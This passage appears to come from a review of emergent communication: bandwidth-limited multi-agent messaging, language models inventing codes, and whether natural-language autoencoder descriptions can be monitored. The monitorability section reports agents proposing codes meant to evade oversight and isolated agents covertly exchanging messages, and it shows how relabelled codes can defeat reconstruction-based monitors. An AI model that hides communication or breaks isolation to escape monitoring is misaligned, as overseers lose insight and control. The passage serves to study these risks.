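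Wang and colleagues justify the charge with a calculation about the link. With a bandwidth of $B$ hertz and $K$ signal levels, a noiseless link can carry at most $2B\log_2K$ bits per second. Suppose the agents send $n$ numbers per second, each rounded to steps of size $\Delta$. A number with entropy $H(X)$ before rounding then takes at least $H(X)-\log_2\Delta$ bits, so

$$H(X)\;\le\;\frac{2B\log_2K}{n}+\log_2\Delta$$

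A number drawn from a standard normal distribution and rounded to the nearest 0.1 takes about 5.4 bits to encode. With a variance of 10 instead of 1, it takes about 7.0 bits.

This calculation limits the entropy of messages, which the penalty on their information does not directly limit. An agent that ignores its input and sends random draws from $r$ incurs no penalty, yet each number still takes 5.4 bits to transmit. The variance of $r$ limits the entropy, and Wang and colleagues set this variance to 1, 5 or 10 to suit different links.

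In the navigation task, agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding. The penalised agents learned faster and scored higher than agents using three earlier methods for limited bandwidth, and kept their lead in teams of five and ten. An intermediate penalty worked best, since a stronger one discarded useful information and a weaker one left more information for the other agents to process. In two StarCraft II battles, penalised agents eventually earned more reward than agents with unlimited communication.

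Results were less consistent in a chase between four predators and two prey. The researchers trained both sides with each method and matched them against each other. Penalised predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. When the researchers compressed messages at test time, penalised predators scored 27 to 46 against prey that had trained without a penalty and whose messages were heavily compressed, while predators trained without a penalty scored 18 to 26. Against penalised prey with uncompressed messages, penalised predators scored 10 to 12, while the others scored 22 to 29.

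### Discrete messages and the option of silence

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines an information bottleneck with a codebook and lets agents stay silent. Four agents search for three to five targets on a 20-by-20 grid where some obstacles move. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. At each step, a gate network determines whether an agent sends a message. If it does, the agent quantises its observation to one of 16 codebook entries, which takes 4 bits to send.

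| Method | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random gate, same codebook method | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Continuous messages with a bottleneck | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Attention-based messages | 31.5% | 2,200 |
| Sharing full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Gate, codebook and bottleneck | 38.8% | 800 |

The full method used 71% fewer bits than sharing everything, with no loss of success. It is less certain that the method also succeeds more often. When Farooq and Iqbal gave the full-sharing agents a network of equal size, the agents had a 36.1% success rate, and the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.048, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

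The agents sent fewer bits because of two penalties on speaking, not the penalty on information. Every message takes 4 bits whatever it conveys, so the bit count depends only on how often the agents speak. The two penalties are a deduction of 0.1 from the reward for each message and a small extra penalty on the gate's probability of opening. Agents sent 2,891 bits per episode with neither penalty, 1,245 or 1,090 with only one, and 800 with both. They learned to be nearly silent while moving through open ground and to talk most when someone found a target.

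The complexity penalty has a weight of only 0.0001 in the overall loss, and the study does not test the full method without it. In the table, agents with continuous messages and a bottleneck used 7% fewer bits than agents with full sharing, but their success rate was six points lower. The study is therefore good evidence for penalising agents each time they send a message, but provides little evidence about penalising the information they send. These penalties differ in the same way as a length penalty and an information penalty on sequences of symbols.

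Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge another problem, which VQ-VIB shares. The penalty acts on the continuous vector $Z$ before quantisation, but the agents transmit only the index $M$ of a codebook entry. To check how much this matters, they estimated the share of information about the observations $S$ that survives the rounding:

$$\rho=\frac{I(S;M)}{I(S;Z)}$$

The ratio of the information in the message to the information in the vector was between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the size of the codebook, and 0.88 with 16 entries. If that is right, a limit on the vector's information is a fairly close limit on the message's. But the agents' use of the codebook had an entropy of 3.1 bits, so a message can't carry more than that, and a ratio of 0.88 implies that a vector of 64 numbers carried at most about 3.5 bits. The researchers estimated the two quantities by different methods, and the neural estimator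 for the vector targets a lower bound. If it underestimated the vector's information, the true ratio is below 0.88.

The ratio also leaves out the larger gap, between $I(S;Z)$ and the upper bound on it that the loss penalises. In the earlier example with two inputs, that bound was 3.34 bits, although no message could carry more than 1 bit.

Larger teams did worse, although the researchers trained a new policy for each team size.

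| Agents | Success | Bits per episode | Bits per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 420 | 210 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 800 | 200 |
| 6 | 35.1% | 1,350 | 225 |
| 8 | 31.8% | 2,101 | 263 |

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that coordination gets harder with more agents and that 16 symbols may be too few for a team of eight. All of their experiments use this one artificial environment.

Teams can also cope with limited bandwidth in other tasks. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), agents with a first-person view searched a 3D maze for a hidden target. The bottleneck scores a message by how much it reduces a partner's uncertainty about what will happen next, rather than by how much it conveys about the sender's current view. Agents sent most of their messages from central junctions and from deep inside dead ends, where a partner was most likely to guess wrong.

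Cutting the bandwidth from 128 bits per step to 4 lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 64.4%, compared with a drop from 67.6% to 28.6% for agents that broadcast everything. Part of this gap is unrelated to the messages, because the first group also had a separate system for deciding where to explore. Broadcasting everything is also a poor strategy when agents can send only 4 bits per step.

*SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the complexity penalty. One agent watches the traffic from phone apps and signals what the apps need, and another allocates radio resources. A learned filter drops the least useful parts of a message when the link narrows. With the filter alone, the agents' peak accuracy was no higher than the baseline's, which was about 76%. With both the filter and the penalty, they reached about 96% at a third of the bandwidth the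 baseline needed for its peak. However, the agents without the penalty also used large, unregularised networks, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

### Language models with a notebook

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model gpt-5.4-mini invent a code for eight objects over 200 rounds. The objects combine two colours, two shapes and two sizes. In each round, both agents see the same four objects, and the speaker sends a short string of letters to indicate the target. Both then learn what the target was. The model's weights never change, so anything the agents learn has to be in the text they receive at the start of the next round.

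All agents saw a record of the last 20 rounds. Some also had a scratchpad, up to 150 words of private notes that they rewrote after every round. The researchers call the others stateless. The table gives accuracy over the last 50 rounds, where random guessing would give 25%.

| Possible messages | Form of message | With scratchpad | Stateless | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 symbols from 2 | 54% | 54% | 8 |
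| 25 | 2 symbols from 5 | 87% | 75% | 3 |
| 27 | 3 symbols from 3 | 65% | 66% | 3 |
| 64 | 3 symbols from 4 | 76% | 58% | 3 |

Naming eight objects without relying on context takes 3 bits, the most that eight messages can carry. This setting gave the worst results in the table, although some researchers expect a channel this tight to encourage compositional codes. Runs tended either to succeed or to stall early. With no spare messages, a speaker that accidentally uses one message for two objects can fix the mistake only if both agents notice which message has fallen out of use. Chaabouni and colleagues' trained networks also needed many more possible messages than objects.

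The 3-bit floor doesn't strictly apply to this game, because the listener has only four candidates. If each of four messages stood for two objects, the agents could win 79% of the time, since the listener would have to guess only when both objects that share the message are candidates, which happens in three games out of seven. The agents won about half their games with four possible messages and did little better with eight, so the size of the channel wasn't what limited them.

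Talebirad and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the form of memory matters more than channel capacity. The scratchpad gave a 12-point advantage with 25 possible messages but none with 27, where messages were one symbol longer. With 64 possible messages, doubling the record to 40 rounds didn't help a stateless agent, while an agent with a scratchpad reached 94% with a record of ten rounds. That last comparison used a single run per setting.

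Most of the codes were lookup tables, with one arbitrary message per object. With 25 possible messages, agents with a scratchpad were the most accurate in the table, but their codes had an average topographic similarity of only 0.10. In one exception, a speaker wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" in its notebook, with a rule to mention colour and shape first. Its listener still kept a list of whole messages, and got 88% right with the help of the candidates. Agents have little reason to develop a more structured code for eight objects, since a table of eight entries fits easily into 150 words. Talebirad and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef in which language models passed a code down through generations, and codes that began with a signal for each whole object became more compositional.

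### Writing the code into the prompt

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) tests whether two different language models find a systematic code when there are too many objects to list. GLM-5 is the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the listener. Each object is a string of meaningless letters, and each message is a string of two other letters. The speaker doesn't see the candidates the listener chooses from, and the only feedback is whether the listener chose correctly.

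Each agent can see its last 19 rounds. From time to time, a third model reads an agent's scored games and rewrites that agent's instructions, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores better on a validation set. In the first game, each object has four letters with eight possible values each, which makes 4,096 objects. Messages have 12 binary symbols, so there are also 4,096 possible messages. The second game has 216 objects and 256 messages. The table gives accuracy on objects the agents had never seen.

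| Instructions | Past rounds visible at test | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 33% | 4% |
| Original | yes | 25% | 2% |
| Rewritten, no past rounds in training | no | 45% | 5% |
| Rewritten, past rounds in training | yes | 89% | 9% |
| Rewritten, past rounds in training | no | 91% | 11% |
| *Best guess without knowing the code* | | 59% | 6% |

Guessing produces a high score in the first game because an object with a repeated letter produces a repeated block of symbols, which rules out some candidates. Only agents whose instructions had been rewritten in light of past rounds did better than guessing. Their code gave each letter its own block of three symbols. It kept working when the researchers hid the past rounds, so the agents needed only the instructions to use it.

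The code was ordinary binary counting, with the eight letters numbered in the order the instructions listed them. Both agents' instructions ended up containing this rule, although neither agent's optimiser had access to the other's games. Anand and colleagues chose two different models because two copies of one model might share habits. But by default one model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote both agents' instructions, which could have reintroduced shared habits. Those habits can't be the whole explanation, since the same optimiser reached only 45% when the agents had no past rounds to learn from.

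In the second game, objects have three letters with six possible values each, and messages have eight binary symbols. Telling six values apart takes three binary symbols, so a compositional code, with a separate block for each letter, would need nine. The channel is also too small for a compositional code in Resnick and colleagues' example of five colours and five shapes. One code that fits the second game treats the letters as digits of a number in base 6 and writes that number in binary. For example, the digits 3, 5 and 4 give $3\times36+5\times6+4=142$, which is 10001110 in binary.

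The agents' first attempts failed. When the researchers gave the listener the speaker's rule, it was right 97% of the time, so it could use the rule but hadn't discovered it. It typically had only one successful round in view to learn from, and the speaker often used one message for several objects. The researchers then penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the listener's view for longer, and optimised the speaker first. The penalty on reuse encourages the speaker to use different messages for different objects, which is the opposite of what a complexity penalty does.

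With these changes, speakers settled on the base-6 rule in four of seven attempts. When Opus 4.8 rewrote the listener's instructions, one of ten runs learned the whole rule and reached 88% on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, with the same successful speaker, all four runs learned the rule. Like some of Chaabouni and colleagues' trained networks, these agents could describe new objects with a code that has no separate part for each attribute.

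### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a code readable

In the successful runs, the rewritten instructions explain the rule in English, so anyone can read the code. Neural networks keep their codes in their weights, and agents may have reasons to keep a code obscure. Anand and colleagues cite field observations of language-model agents proposing codes to each other, including codes designed to evade oversight. They also cite an investigation of agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI evaluation but found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

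Requiring messages to be in English might make them readable. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a method that does this. One language model describes in English an internal state of another, called an activation, which is a long list of numbers. A second model rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This is a reconstruction game with English messages, meant to let people monitor what a model is doing.

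Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can show that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Let $S$ be the speaker, which turns an activation into a text, and $R$ the listener, which turns the text back into an activation. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling that replaces each text with another. If the speaker applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the listener undoes it before reading, then

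$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ S)=R\circ S$$

The rebuilt activation is unchanged, so every score that depends only on the input and its reconstruction is also unchanged. But an outsider who reads the texts at face value now sees different claims. The second half of the proof shows that an outsider reading the relabelled texts scores the same as one who misreads the original texts in the corresponding way.

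With the rods, for example, the listener's average squared error under the four-word code is 0.25. If both agents swap the word for rods 1 and 2 with the word for rods 7 and 8, their error is still 0.25. An outsider who knows only the old meanings now has an average squared error of 18.25, which is worse than the 5.25 from having no message at all. The agents do equally well with all 24 ways of assigning four words to the four pairs of rods. Lewis made the same observation about Paul Revere's lanterns.

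The argument also covers informativeness terms, because they reward reconstruction too, and it extends to the rest of the three-part objective. A one-to-one relabelling doesn't change $I(X;M)$, and it doesn't change utility if the listener undoes it. So no weighting of utility, informativeness and complexity can favour words that people would understand over any other labelling of the same categories. A length penalty can favour some labellings over others, since it rewards short messages for common things, but it treats messages of equal length the same.

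The resemblance to human colour naming in earlier experiments is only between categories, because the normalised information distance ignores labels by design. Informativeness can still indirectly help an outsider interpret the messages, because it gives similar objects similar codebook vectors. Tucker and colleagues relied on this similarity to translate messages into English, but they also needed paired examples of messages and English words, which the objective doesn't supply.

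The proof shows what reconstruction can't guarantee, but it doesn't show how trained systems behave. Denamganaï's pairs started from English explanations written by another model, so nothing in particular would have pushed them into a private code. However, an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that reconstruction doesn't make descriptions more truthful. A pair that started with implausible explanations accounted for 68% of the variance in the activations, and the standard pair 70%. Yet judges found only 0.7% of the first pair's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard pair's.

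### Testing the descriptions on an outsider

Denamganaï then tested how much the descriptions help, using about 95 chatbot conversations and the activations they produced in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B wrote short true accounts, then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "reality-shifting" with time travel. A language-model judge had to pick the true account after reading either the description of a single activation or the transcript.

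A judge can spot a false account without any evidence, so the researcher also ran each judge with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor. The gain is the improvement over the floor with the right evidence, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score. For example, the judge reading descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of $(0.615-0.563)/(1-0.563)=12\%$. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. With the transcript as evidence, it was nearly 100%, or 92% when the true account was reworded.

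The descriptions did convey the general subject. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857. Reconstruction training compares an activation only with its reconstructed copy, so the description is never required to rule out similar alternatives. Denamganaï therefore expected descriptions to identify a conversation but not its details. Guo and colleagues found something similar in referential games, where agents that rarely met similar distractors developed less expressive codes.

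The gap between 12% and nearly 100% overstates what the descriptions lose, for two reasons. The researcher used a judge reading the same transcripts to discard false accounts that weren't clearly false, which makes the transcript look better. The description also covers only one activation near the end of the conversation, while the transcript contains the whole conversation. A simple linear probe trained on the activations gained only 17%, and 5% when the true account was reworded, so many details may be hard to recover from the activation at all.

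Private codes weren't the main cause either. If a pair had developed its own conventions, its own listener should understand the descriptions better than a listener from the other model's pair. Qwen's listener had no such advantage, and Gemma's had a 12-point advantage only when the true account kept its original wording.

A second test removes some of these doubts. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that sometimes came with a hint, and a judge had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer. The transcript can't settle this, because it looks similar whether the model followed the hint or would have given the same answer anyway. The researcher could find out by asking the same question without the hint. A probe trained for the purpose could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges reading them recovered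 little of this information.

### Decoding with a list of attributes

When a code is not in English, an outsider can work backwards from messages whose inputs are known. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates one version of this. Its algorithm groups messages by an attribute of the input, such as the shape in a picture, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never change in any group. The result is a list of patterns, each linked to the attributes its messages share. In tests on messages about pairs of shapes and about photographs of people, animals and round objects, the algorithm found patterns that correspond to attributes.

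The analyst has to supply the list of attributes, and the method works best on codes that encode each attribute in a fixed position. On a perfect version of Anand and colleagues' base-6 code, it would find that the last symbol shows whether the last letter stands for an odd digit, and that the first symbol is constant for five of the six possible first letters. It would find nothing for the middle letter, because changing the other two letters can change every symbol in the message.
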